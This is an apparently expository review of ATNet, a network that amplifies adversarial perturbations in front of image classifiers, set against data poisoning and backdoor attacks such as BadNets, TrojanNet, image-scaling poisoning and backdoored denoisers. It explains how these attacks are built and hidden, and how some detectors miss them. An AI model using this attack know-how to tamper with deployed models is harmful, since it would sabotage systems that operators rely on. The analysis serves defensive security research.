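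Perturbations computed for the pipeline were nearly harmless with ATNet off. F alone still labelled 94.89% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas BIM perturbations of the same maximum size computed for F alone cut its accuracy to 49.89%. The linear model predicts this, because a gradient attack on the pipeline follows the directions that G amplifies, and F alone barely responds to those directions.

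### Results

The main experiment used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.004, or about one grey level. Adding ATNet lowered clean accuracy from 95.00% to 94.28%, and accuracy under a ten-step untargeted attack from 49.89% to 3.31%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. It also raised the success rate of targeted attacks, which aimed at a random wrong label, from 17.94% to 86.52%. When the targeted attack images created with ATNet on were classified with it off, they produced the attacker's label only 0.42% of the time.

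The table compares this with the other experiments. Each cell gives the value without ATNet, then with it. In every case, the researchers trained ATNet on perturbations from the ten-step targeted attack.

| Classifier and data | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.05 | 99.49% → 99.02% | 93.28% → 0.77% | 1.23% → 42.57% |
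| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 95.00% → 94.28% | 49.89% → 3.31% | 17.94% → 86.52% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 90.69% → 89.71% | 86.17% → 7.12% | 1.94% → 83.19% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained, ImageNet subset | 0.01 | 59.06% → 58.96% | 35.92% → 0.30% | 0.36% → 93.16% |

The classifier is slightly less accurate on clean pictures with the pre-processing network than without it. It makes 72 more errors on 10,000 test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 5 more on 5,000 from the ImageNet subset.

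The adversarially trained classifiers provide the strongest evidence. At this budget, adversarial training raised ResNet18's accuracy under attack from 49.89% to 86.17%. Putting ATNet in front removed nearly all of that resistance, as one would expect if G enlarges perturbations beyond what F can tolerate.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues used only an adversarially trained classifier, because standard attacks already broke the ordinary ResNet50 easily. This limits the practical value of the attack. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes 8 grey levels as a commonly used perturbation budget, about eight times the budget in the CIFAR-10 tests. An attacker who can change each pixel value by that much usually doesn't need ATNet against an ordinary classifier. ATNet is useful when the perturbation has to be much smaller or the classifier is robust.

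The ImageNet training set had only 5,000 pictures, five from each of the 1,000 categories, out of more than a million available. In a second run, the researchers trained ATNet on 750 categories and tested it on the other 250. Targeted attacks there succeeded 91.68% of the time, so ATNet had not just memorised weaknesses of the categories in its training set. In a similar test, the original denoiser had raised accuracy under attack on 250 unseen categories from about 15% to between 66% and 74%, depending on the size of the perturbation.

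ATNet's results also depended on how the researchers trained it. The version trained on one-step perturbations reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under the one-step attack to 9.56%, from 66.86% for the classifier alone. The version in the table reduced it only to 44.57%. On handwritten digits, even targeted attacks succeeded more often with the one-step version (84.99%) than with the version trained on targeted attacks (42.57%). Hu and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, with no measure of how much the results would vary if they repeated the training, so small differences between versions may mean little.

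All of these classifiers are convolutional networks designed in the mid-2010s or earlier. The attack has not been tested on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compare them with one another. The researchers also did not run any detection method against ATNet, so their claim that it can escape inspection rests on the accuracy figures and the switch.

### Other classifiers behind the same network

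An attacker may not have the exact classifier, so Hu and colleagues put three versions of ATNet trained with ResNet18 in front of three other CIFAR-10 classifiers: a small convolutional network, AlexNet and VGG9. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case.

The results under attack look mixed. Adding ATNet raised the success rate of targeted attacks from 9.50% to between 72.47% and 84.23% on VGG9, and from 5.58% to between 54.99% and 65.19% on AlexNet. But it barely helped the ten-step untargeted attack against the small network, where accuracy was 26.36% without ATNet and between 22.71% and 26.96% with it.

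The last result probably shows a weakness in the attack, not resistance in the classifier. Any picture that a targeted attack moves to the wrong label also counts as an untargeted success. The targeted attack left the small network with at most 3.39% accuracy, so a good untargeted attack should have done at least as well. The fairest summary therefore takes the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached:

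| Classifier | Without ATNet | With ATNet, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 26.36% | 0.89% to 3.39% |
| VGG9 | 62.37% | 7.70% to 10.87% |
| AlexNet | 71.91% | 14.24% to 28.83% |

By this measure, ATNet made all three classifiers much more vulnerable, although AlexNet kept more of its accuracy than the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weaknesses of different classifiers have something in common. The original denoiser also worked in front of a classifier that was not used to train it, raising that classifier's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% with perturbations of 16 grey levels.

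ATNet carries over to the new classifier, but the attacker appears to compute new perturbations using the gradients of the new pipeline. This differs from transferring adversarial examples between models. The experiment does not show that someone without access to VGG9 could attack it through ATNet.

### A rugged loss surface

When Hu and colleagues raised the budget ε for the ten-step targeted attack on ResNet18 with ATNet on, the attack's success rate fell. This seems impossible at first, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse.

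They suspected the search was the problem and repeated the attack with 50 steps instead of ten. The success rate then rose steadily with ε. They also plotted the classifier's loss around a picture, along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. The surface was fairly smooth without ATNet and much more rugged with it.

The two-pixel example suggests why amplification would do this. With a gain of 40, F's loss surface appears compressed by a factor of 40 along the second pixel, so gentle slopes become steep. This puts a wrong label close to the starting point, which helps the attacker, but it also makes the gradient change quickly from place to place, so a long step can overshoot. The attack takes longer steps when the budget is larger, so ten steps can end at a worse point for the attacker with a large ε than with a small one.

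The researchers suggest that ruggedness may also explain why the one-step attack sometimes beat the ten-step untargeted attack in the transfer tests. They give the same reason for why DeepFool became slightly less reliable on handwritten digits, where it left up to 7.4% accuracy with ATNet on and 0.5% without it. DeepFool's linear approximation gets worse as the surface becomes more rugged.

The ten-step search was still good enough for training. A version of ATNet trained on 50-step perturbations did only slightly better and took about five times as long to train. The ten-step search is less adequate for evaluation, because its figures overstate how much accuracy the pipeline would keep against a more careful attacker, especially at larger budgets.

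### Does ATNet really amplify?

Hu and colleagues say that ATNet selectively amplifies the noise in adversarial pictures. In the images they present as evidence, ATNet's output looks clean when the input is clean and contains visible noise when the input is perturbed. They do not report the gain, ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖ / ‖δ‖, which would be easy to calculate.

Their other results give a rough estimate of how much G amplifies perturbations. In the Carlini-Wagner attack on ResNet18 alone, the mean L2 size of the perturbations was 0.184. With ATNet on, it was 0.0497 for the best version and 0.0567 for the worst, while the attack succeeded on every picture in both cases. If F is about as robust around G(x) as around x, then G has to turn a perturbation of 0.0497 into one of at least 0.184, a gain of at least 3.7.

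On handwritten digits, the same attack's mean perturbation shrank from 1.549 to between 0.0138 and 0.0429, a factor of 36 to 112. (The paper attributes these results to handwritten digits in the text but to CIFAR-10 in the table's caption.) The linear model may explain why the difference is so large. Digit pictures hardly vary in their outer pixels, which leaves room for a very large gain there, larger than CIFAR-10 photographs allow. Nobody has tested whether ATNet uses the outer pixels.

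The estimate may wrongly assume that F is as robust around G(x) as around x. The identity loss compares logits, not pixels, so G could add to every picture a pattern that barely changes the logits but moves the picture to where F is less robust. Liao and colleagues found that their denoiser added a helpful pattern, so a harmful one is plausible. Part of ATNet's effect on F would then come from this pattern rather than from amplification.

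Two measurements would help separate these explanations: the gain of G for adversarial perturbations and for random noise of the same size, and the robustness of F around G(x) when the attacker works directly on F's input. Liao and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison would also show how much of the growth happens in G and how much in F. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) similarly follows a perturbation through an encoder and then the classifier behind it, in other pipelines.

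It is also unclear how ATNet affects perturbations computed for F alone. In the linear model, G amplifies them only slightly. Hu and colleagues did not test them with ATNet, so their figures apply only to attackers who take ATNet into account.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

The Carlini-Wagner perturbations behind ATNet are so small that rounding to the whole grey levels of an eight-bit file could erase most of them. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.0497, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 0.0009 (0.0497/√3,072), or 0.23 of a grey level. Rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. If the changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.23 levels, rounding would remove about 97% of them.

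The corresponding figure for ResNet18 without ATNet is 0.85 of a grey level, so far more of that perturbation would survive. Part of ATNet's measured advantage therefore comes from perturbations too fine for image files to represent. An image file can still store a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.0497, for instance one that changes about 160 of the 3,072 values by one level each. It is unknown whether such a sparse perturbation would fool the pipeline.

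Carlini and Wagner noted that rounding rarely matters for large perturbations but does matter for ones as small as theirs. When rounding broke an attack, they searched for a fix by changing one pixel value at a time by whole levels until the attack worked again. This search never failed in their experiments.

Without such a step, rounding can make attacks much less successful. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) tested 20 publicly available attack and verification tools at their default settings, and rounding reduced the success of 14 of them. On ImageNet pictures, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and DeepFool's fell from 100% to 23%. BIM's success rate did not fall, because the original version changes pixels in steps of whole grey levels. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that attacks that look for the smallest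 perturbation are affected most because they stop just across the boundary between two classes, and rounding can push the picture back.

BIM's immunity to rounding probably doesn't extend to ATNet's ten-step results on CIFAR-10. The total budget is 0.004, or 1.02 grey levels, so ten small steps must each be a fraction of a level. Some final changes will be under half a level and round to zero, while others will round up to a full level. Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy after rounding, so the effect on the 3.31% figure is unknown.

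The one-step results should hold up much better. FGSM changes almost every value by 1.02 levels, which rounding reduces to one level. The perturbation therefore keeps its pattern and loses only 2% of its size. This makes the drop from 66.86% to 9.56% under the one-step attack the best evidence that ATNet could work with ordinary image files.

An attacker could also plan for rounding. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats rounding as a separate problem, choosing which nearby whole level to use for each value instead of always taking the closest. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that saving and reloading an optimised image could disrupt an attack on a language model that accepts images, and counters this by adding random noise about the size of the rounding error at every optimisation step. Either method could be combined with ATNet.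 The training loop could also use rounded perturbations from the start, so that G learns to amplify changes that an image file can store.

Nobody appears to have published such a test, or any replication or direct follow-up of ATNet, in 2025 or 2026. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes a somewhat similar attack that places a mask over a face picture before the classifier receives it. The mask changes colour and brightness over whole regions of the face, and the attack largely withstood slight shifts, blurring and JPEG compression. ATNet's perturbations are much fainter, and their resistance to these changes has not been measured.

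## How does it differ from data poisoning?

Hu and colleagues did not change the weights of the classifier behind ATNet. Data poisoning, by contrast, corrupts the training data, so the damage ends up in the classifier's weights, whatever software later runs in front of it.

A poisoner therefore has to act before or during training. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data, contrasts poisoning with evasion, the use of adversarial examples against a finished model. An amplifying pre-processor makes evasion easier. The attacker can install it after the developer has trained and tested the classifier, but must also submit a perturbed picture, whereas some poisoners never have to submit anything.

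Data poisoning and ATNet also leave evidence in different places. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues argue in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) that effective poisoning must leave a statistical trace in the dataset. Their proof guarantees only that a test can detect it better than guessing, though their test did much better in experiments. Such a test would not reveal ATNet, which never alters the training data.

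If a developer discards the weights and trains a new classifier from scratch on clean data, the poison has no further effect. Continuing to train the old weights is less reliable because, as Esfandiari and colleagues point out, further training cannot always remove the errors. A hostile pre-processor stays in place in both cases. It may work less well with the new classifier, because the attacker trained it against the old weights. However, versions of ATNet trained with ResNet18 still weakened three classifiers of other designs, and a retrained ResNet18 would probably resemble the original more closely than those three do. The steganogram decoder doesn't depend on the classifier's weights at all. Replacing the pre-processor stops ATNet at once but leaves poisoned weights unchanged.

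### What poisoners want

Some poisoners want to lower a classifier's accuracy on everything. Lu, Yang and colleagues tried this in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024), on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose earlier layers were already trained, so the poison could affect only the last layer. Adding poisoned pictures equal to 3% of the training set lowered accuracy by 29.54%, but those pictures looked like nonsense. Poison made to resemble ordinary pictures lowered accuracy by only 2.50%. Attackers who can alter the whole training set do far more damage. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that models trained on adversarial examples can do worse than random guessing. Any test on ordinary pictures would reveal such damage.

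Other poisoning attacks aim to make the classifier get one chosen input wrong. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who poisons the training data so that the model approves their loan. *Poison Frogs!* (2018) describes a way to do this with correctly labelled pictures. The attacker alters pictures from one class until the network's internal features for them nearly match those for the target picture. A network trained on the altered pictures then puts the target in that class. The target needs no alteration, and accuracy on other pictures does not suffer. With an amplifying pre-processor, the attacker can cause errors on almost any picture but has to perturb each one.

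A third aim of data poisoning is to make the classifier easier to attack later, which ATNet also does. This kind of poisoning requires changing both the training data and the input at the time of use.

### Planting sensitivity to a faint signal

Tanay and colleagues tried this in the 2018 paper that introduced the steganogram decoder. They had found it hard to tilt convolutional layers by editing weights, so they used training to tilt them instead. They trained WRN-16-8, a wide convolutional network with 16 layers, on CIFAR-10.

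To make a signal that natural pictures hardly contain, they first took a picture of an apple from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. They kept only the part of it that lay in the directions in which the CIFAR-10 pictures vary least, which together account for the last 0.5% of the variance. They then set the strength of the added signal at three times the level that 99% of the training pictures naturally stay below. The added signal was imperceptible, and its strength follows the rule from the linear model that an attacker's perturbation should be a few times larger than the natural variation.

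During training, half of the pictures were clean and half carried the signal and the same wrong label. The signal started at ten times its final strength and faded over the first 50 of 200 passes through the data, which helped the network learn it. The researchers trained a separate network for each of five different apples. Average accuracy on clean pictures was 94.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.19%, compared with 95.2% for a network trained without poison.

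They then lowered the share of poisoned pictures from 50% to 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The networks became extremely vulnerable to the signal at 50%, 1% and 0.1%, while the clean network did not. The effect dropped markedly only at 0.01%.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so 0.1% is 50 pictures and 0.01% is five. Carlini and Terzis successfully planted a visible patch by poisoning only 0.01% of their training set, but that set was so large that this meant 300 pictures. The number of poisoned examples may therefore matter more than their share, although the two experiments also differ in other ways. An attacker could realistically control 0.01% of a large dataset. *SAGE* cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled that much of a web-scale dataset, such as LAION-400M, by buying expired domains that the dataset takes its pictures from.

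Tanay and colleagues called their method "a poisoning attack facilitating future evasion attacks". The same signal works on every picture, so the attacker needs no gradients to use it. But the researchers tested each network only with its own signal, so the experiment does not show whether the poisoned networks were also easier to fool with other perturbations.

### Poisoning adversarial training

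In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues sought a general loss of robustness. Their attack targets developers who use adversarial training. Attacking an ordinarily trained network this way would have little point, because it already had 0% accuracy under PGD in their tests, even with clean training data.

The attacker changes every training picture by up to 8 grey levels and leaves the labels correct. Each change makes the picture easier to classify. The attacker computes it using a separate, slightly robust network, lowering the loss for the correct label instead of raising it as the usual attack does.

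A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why helpful changes do harm. Suppose a picture has one strong feature, which averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 30,000 weak features, which average +0.01 and −0.01. Each feature varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1/3. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.02 can turn a weak feature's average from +0.01 to −0.01. Adversarial training against such attacks therefore produces a classifier that ignores the weak features and relies on the strong one, and this classifier is right about 99.8% of the time under attack.

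Now the poisoner moves every feature in the training data by 0.02 towards the correct class. The weak features then average 0.03, and the simulated attacks in training reduce them only to 0.01, so they still seem useful and the classifier learns to rely on them. When the classifier is in use, the weak features average 0.01 again. An attacker can reverse them, and accuracy under attack falls to about 0.1%. On clean pictures, this classifier is slightly more accurate than the robust one because it uses more evidence.

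Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Each cell below gives the value without poison, then the value with poison. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard combination of several methods, with a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% |
| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% |
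| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% → 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% → 12.53% |

A developer who compared the two CIFAR-10 networks only on clean pictures would choose the poisoned one, because ATNet slightly lowered clean accuracy. Under attack, however, ATNet did far more damage with about an eighth of the budget.

The poisoner also needs control of most of the training set. When 90% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 41.51%, compared with 50.63% for clean data. Poisoning only 20% left accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.56%. But the poisoner doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, since poison made with ResNet-18 also weakened five others. Tao and colleagues suggest that the attacker might be the data's owner, such as a company that has to release a dataset but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from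 it.

The developer can respond to poisoning by training with a larger budget. In the simplified model, a budget of 0.03 is enough to eliminate the poisoned weak features. More generally, twice the poisoner's budget is always enough, because every perturbed version of the original picture then lies within the training budget of the poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, training with a budget of 14 grey levels restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63%, with clean accuracy at 80.00%. A hostile pre-processor with a high gain might require a much larger increase in the training budget.

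### Poisoning a certificate

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues attacked a formal guarantee in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020). Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

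r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a 98% to 2% vote gives a certified radius of about 0.51, and a 60% to 40% vote gives about 0.06.

The inner part of the attack trains a classifier on the poisoned data with a method designed for robustness, and the outer part adjusts the poison to shrink that classifier's average certified radius on one class. On CIFAR-10, the researchers targeted ships, changing training pictures of them by at most 0.03 per pixel value (about 8 grey levels) and leaving the labels correct.

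For a network trained on noisy pictures, the average radius for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The average perturbation that PGD needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell by a factor of about 13, from 1.754 to 0.132. But the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures of ships also fell, from 85.76% to 26.84%, so an ordinary test that reported accuracy by class would expose the attack.

Some of the fall in the average comes from those extra mistakes, since a misclassified picture counts as having a radius of zero. But the guarantees also shrank for the ships that were classified correctly. Dividing by the share of correct answers gives them an average radius of about 0.61 before and 0.22 after.

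The attack did less harm when the victim used stronger training methods. With one that directly maximises the certified radius, the average radius fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and accuracy from 83.84% to 72.41%. Ordinary poison, however, hardly worked against robust training. Poison designed to ruin accuracy on one class cut that accuracy from 92.71% to 0.36% under standard training, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% when the victim trained on noisy pictures. Mehra and colleagues succeeded because they designed their poison with robust training in mind.

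Later work on poisoning also targets robustness. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) proposes adding a tiny visible sticker to every training picture to lower both clean accuracy and robustness, so that owners can protect their data from unauthorised use. A survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), treats attacks on robustness as a separate category. It describes one scheme, ARPS, that lowers robustness while preserving normal performance, much as ATNet does.

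### A pre-processor that also runs during training

The distinction is less clear when the same pre-processor runs during both training and use, as resizing and normalisation usually do. The classifier then learns from G(x) instead of x, so a malicious G alters the training data even if every stored image is clean.

A classifier trained on G's output may learn to compensate for G. In the two-pixel example, a gain of k = 400 made an unchanged F mislabel many natural images. A new F trained on G's output can undo this by subtracting 400 times the second pixel. That restores clean accuracy to 100% and removes the vulnerability, because the attacker again needs a perturbation of 0.5.

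However, F is much less likely to learn this correction when k = 10, since clean accuracy is 100% without it. If the second pixel never varies in natural pictures, training on them provides no information about it. An attacker who expects the developer to retrain the classifier behind G would therefore choose a gain too small to disturb ordinary pictures. Adversarial training through the whole pipeline would push F to compensate, because the simulated attacks would use the second pixel. Hu and colleagues kept their classifiers fixed, so their results do not show how well ATNet would survive either kind of training.

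An attacker can also use a pre-processor to poison the classifier deliberately, as *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao et al., 2022) demonstrated. Augmentation software makes random changes to training pictures, such as rotations and blurs, so that the classifier learns to tolerate them. Developers often take it from outside libraries without inspecting the code. In the simplest attack, the software occasionally rotates a picture by 45 degrees and changes its label to class 0. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network assigned 100% of pictures rotated this way to class 0. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% without the attack.

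Checking the labels after augmentation could catch this version. Another version keeps both the labels and the look of the pictures plausible. It trains a substitute classifier alongside the real one and chooses the augmentation's random settings so that correctly labelled pictures push the weights in nearly the same direction as poisoned ones would.

Augmentation software normally runs only during training, so the damage is in the weights, as in other poisoning attacks. But retraining on the same clean dataset would not help if the developer used the same software, because it would poison the new classifier too. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) found that non-malicious augmentation can weaken poisoning while maintaining accuracy on ordinary pictures. Rance and colleagues expect such augmentation to be less effective against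 their attack, because later transformations would not undo the malicious one.

Even an honest pre-processor can help a poisoner. Training pictures are usually larger than the network's input, so software shrinks them first, and many scaling methods ignore most of the original pixels when they shrink a picture a great deal. An attacker can change only the pixels that count. Quiring and Rieck used this to hide poison in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020). Given an innocent picture S and a small poisoned picture T, they look for the smallest change Δ such that

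‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ 1,

measured in grey levels. The full-size picture still looks like S, but the network learns from something almost identical to T.

They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to 256 × 256 pixels and let standard software shrink them back to 32 × 32. In one experiment, they added a black square to the corner of some training pictures and changed the labels. Poisoning 5% of the training pictures this way gave the attacker almost perfect control over how the network classified pictures with the square, and hiding the square by scaling did not reduce the success rate. In another experiment, they blended a faint copy of a target picture into correctly labelled pictures of a different class, so that the network would misclassify the target. Hiding the blend by scaling reduced the success rate only slightly.

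The attacker has to know the scaling algorithm and the size of the network's input. Two existing detectors shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. Neither reliably found the hidden squares, because they change too little of the picture. One caught 94.5% of the blended pictures with 1% false alarms, until Quiring and Rieck adjusted the poison to match the brightness distribution it checks. They point out that defences against the poison itself would have to work on the pictures after scaling, since the full-size files in the dataset do not visibly contain it.

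## How does it differ from a backdoor?

Whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who designs a network's architecture, pays someone else to train it, and accepts the returned weights if the network does well on a private set of test pictures. A dishonest trainer has to return a network that passes this check but gives different answers from an honestly trained one whenever the input contains the backdoor's trigger.

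Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor mainly by adding pictures with the trigger and a false label to the training set, so the network learned the ordinary task and the response to the trigger together. In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign. The network recognised the trigger reliably, and its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor also survived when they retrained the network to adapt it from American to Swedish signs, which it still classified 25% worse on average when the trigger was present.

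A backdoor of this kind alters the classifier's weights so that the same trigger works on every picture. ATNet leaves the weights intact, and the attacker computes a new perturbation for each picture.

### A backdoor that leaves the weights alone

Gu and colleagues also considered a simpler design, in which a second network looks for the trigger and overrides the classifier when it finds one. They ruled it out because their customer specifies the architecture and would notice the addition. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, built such a network for victims who download or buy a finished model. They called it TrojanNet. Its output combines with the classifier's roughly as follows:

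y = h(x)·B(x) + (1 − h(x))·F(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the picture contains a trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and B(x) is the label the attacker assigned to that trigger.

TrojanNet has only 32 neurons, in four layers of eight. It reads a fixed patch of 4 × 4 pixels and detects patterns of exactly 5 black and 11 white pixels. There are 4,368 such patterns, so the attacker can give each label of a 1,000-class classifier its own trigger. Tang and colleagues trained TrojanNet to recognize these patterns and to output zeros for many other patches, including random pieces of photographs. This training needs neither the classifier nor its training data.

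A merging layer then adds the two outputs, weighting TrojanNet's by α, which is between 0.5 and 1, and the classifier's by 1 − α. If α is 0.7, a recognised trigger gives the attacker's label a score of about 0.7, while the classifier's top label gets at most 0.3. On an ordinary picture TrojanNet outputs zeros, so the classifier's top label still scores highest. Tang and colleagues report that the triggers worked 100% of the time without reducing accuracy on ordinary pictures.

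### The argument that ATNet is something else

Hu and colleagues describe their method as "very different from Trojan (or backdoor) attacks", two terms that most researchers use interchangeably. They give TrojanNet as their example of the contrast. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Backdoor attacks change the weights or the structure of the target classifier.
2. ATNet changes neither.
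3. So ATNet is a different kind of attack.

Developers often package a finished classifier so that other software can only send it inputs, which leaves an attacker little chance of altering its weights or structure. The attacker would have to insert TrojanNet before packaging, but could add ATNet to the software that prepares the images even after packaging.

ATNet leaves the target unchanged if "the target" means the classifier F. Someone who compared F's file with the developer's original would find no difference, whereas TrojanNet would show up as extra neurons and a new merging layer. But Hu and colleagues add that an attacker can also package ATNet with the classifier. The customer then receives a single network, F∘G, whose structure has changed because it has extra layers in front of F. TrojanNet also leaves every original weight unchanged, so when ATNet is packaged this way, the main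 structural difference is that TrojanNet runs beside the classifier and ATNet runs in front of it.

The premise about backdoors is weaker. Hu and colleagues write only that such attacks "usually" change the weights or structure, and there are exceptions. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attack that alters a network's operations without directly modifying its weights, which let it evade defences that analysed the weights. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also mentions trojans that exploit vulnerabilities in the software libraries that run networks. The conclusion doesn't follow, because how attackers have usually created backdoors doesn't determine what counts as one.

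Gu and colleagues instead define a backdoor by behaviour. In their formal definition, a backdoored network is accurate on ordinary inputs, but its answers differ from those of an honestly trained network on inputs with a certain property. The pipeline with ATNet fits this definition closely. It labels ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures almost as well as the classifier alone, but it mislabels nearly all the pictures that an attacker has perturbed to fool it. The classifier alone labels nearly all of those same pictures correctly.

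The definition of a backdoor needs the comparison with an honest network. Otherwise every classifier would have one, because any ordinary classifier works normally until someone feeds it an adversarial example. Honestly trained networks misclassify these examples too, which is why Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". ATNet is different because somebody has deliberately added a weakness that the honest system did not have. Hu and colleagues' terms also suggest a backdoor, since they call the network a trojan and the perturbation "the trigger".

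ATNet fits less well with another part of Gu and colleagues' definition, which requires the property to be secret and chosen by the attacker. Hu and colleagues chose a budget and a search method, but the perturbations come from the pipeline's gradients, and anyone who ran the same search would find similar ones.

The two definitions of a backdoor are useful to different people. A developer who has to vouch for the classifier cares about where the change was made, and can truthfully say that F has no backdoor. The operator of the whole system cares about behaviour, because somebody has tampered with the system so that crafted inputs would break it, even though the classifier itself is unchanged.

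### What is still different about amplification

Tang and colleagues list three differences between adversarial attacks and backdoors. Adversarial attacks exploit weaknesses a network already has, while backdoors add preset behaviour. Adversarial perturbations are irregular patterns that the attacker finds after training, while backdoor triggers are designed in advance. Adversarial perturbations also usually work on only one input, while a trigger works on all inputs. ATNet resembles an adversarial attack in the last two respects. In the first, it has features of both, because the attacker adds something, but this addition worsens an existing weakness.

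In the equation for TrojanNet, the preset behaviour B(x) does not depend on how F classifies the picture. A trigger could make the system label a stop sign as a giraffe even if F never confuses the two. ATNet has no separate B and can only change F's input, so every wrong label is one that F gives to the altered picture. ATNet also has no obvious equivalent of h(x), which is either on or off. In the linear model, the effect grows in proportion to the perturbation.

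It is less clear how firmly the need for a new perturbation each time separates the two attacks. In the two-pixel example, lowering the second pixel by slightly more than 0.0125 turns every picture of the form (0.5, 0) from "light" to "dark". A pre-processor that amplifies one faint pattern therefore has a fixed trigger, like a classic backdoor. But ATNet can respond differently to different pictures, and Hu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each picture. It is an open question whether one fixed pattern would also work on most pictures, but the algorithm for universal perturbations makes this easy to test.

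The firmer difference is that ATNet has no secret trigger. If an attacker installs TrojanNet on a ten-class classifier, with one trigger for each label, anyone else who wants to use it has to find the right patch of the picture and one of the ten working patterns among 65,536 possible combinations of black and white pixels. The attacker therefore has largely exclusive use of the backdoor. With ATNet, a rival who can compute gradients through the pipeline gets the same benefit as the person who installed it. Attackers who want exclusive access would prefer an ordinary backdoor, while those who only want the system to be fragile may not mind that others can exploit it.

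### A denoiser with a backdoor

Some attacks sit in front of the classifier, as ATNet does, but use the fixed trigger of a classic backdoor. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in image-to-image networks, which take a picture and return a picture. Examples include super-resolution networks (which enlarge small pictures and fill in detail) and denoisers. The attacker trains such a network and offers it for download, and someone else puts it in front of a classifier that the attacker has never seen.

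The attack needs two patterns. One is the trigger t, which the attacker adds to the picture before it goes into the denoiser. The other is a universal perturbation u, which makes a classifier mislabel most pictures. Jiang and colleagues computed u for a classifier of their own, ResNet152, and relied on its transferring to others. They then trained the denoiser G to remove noise from ordinary pictures and, whenever it received t, to put u into its output. In simplified notation, the two losses are

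L_main = ‖G(x_noisy) − x_clean‖₂

L_back = ‖G(x_noisy + t) − (x_clean + u)‖₂.

Neither loss includes the classifier. Hu and colleagues had to pass gradients through F to train ATNet, but here the attacker uses a classifier only once, to compute u.

When the two losses push the weights in opposite directions, the researchers subtract from the gradient of L_back its component along the gradient of L_main, so that training the backdoor does less damage to the denoising. Hu and colleagues use the same subtraction to keep their one-step perturbations harmless when ATNet is off.

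Jiang and colleagues first tested the attack with a simpler goal, making the network return an unrelated picture of a bug whenever it received the trigger. A visible patch in the corner worked as a trigger but harmed ordinary denoising. In one network, MPRNet, it lowered the similarity between denoised and noise-free pictures from 0.91 to 0.75, measured with SSIM, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. They got better results by searching for a faint pattern, within 15 grey levels per value, that already pushed the network's output towards the target. With that trigger, the score for ordinary pictures was 0.92. So this backdoor also starts from a weakness that the network already has, but in the denoiser rather than the classifier.

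The experiments on attacking classifiers used ImageNet images, five denoisers and three pretrained classifiers. The table gives the range across the five denoisers, with accuracy measured on ordinary images and attack success on images with the trigger.

| Classifier | Accuracy, honest denoiser | Accuracy, backdoored denoiser | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.16% to 72.08% | 69.80% to 71.56% | 72.48% to 72.82% |
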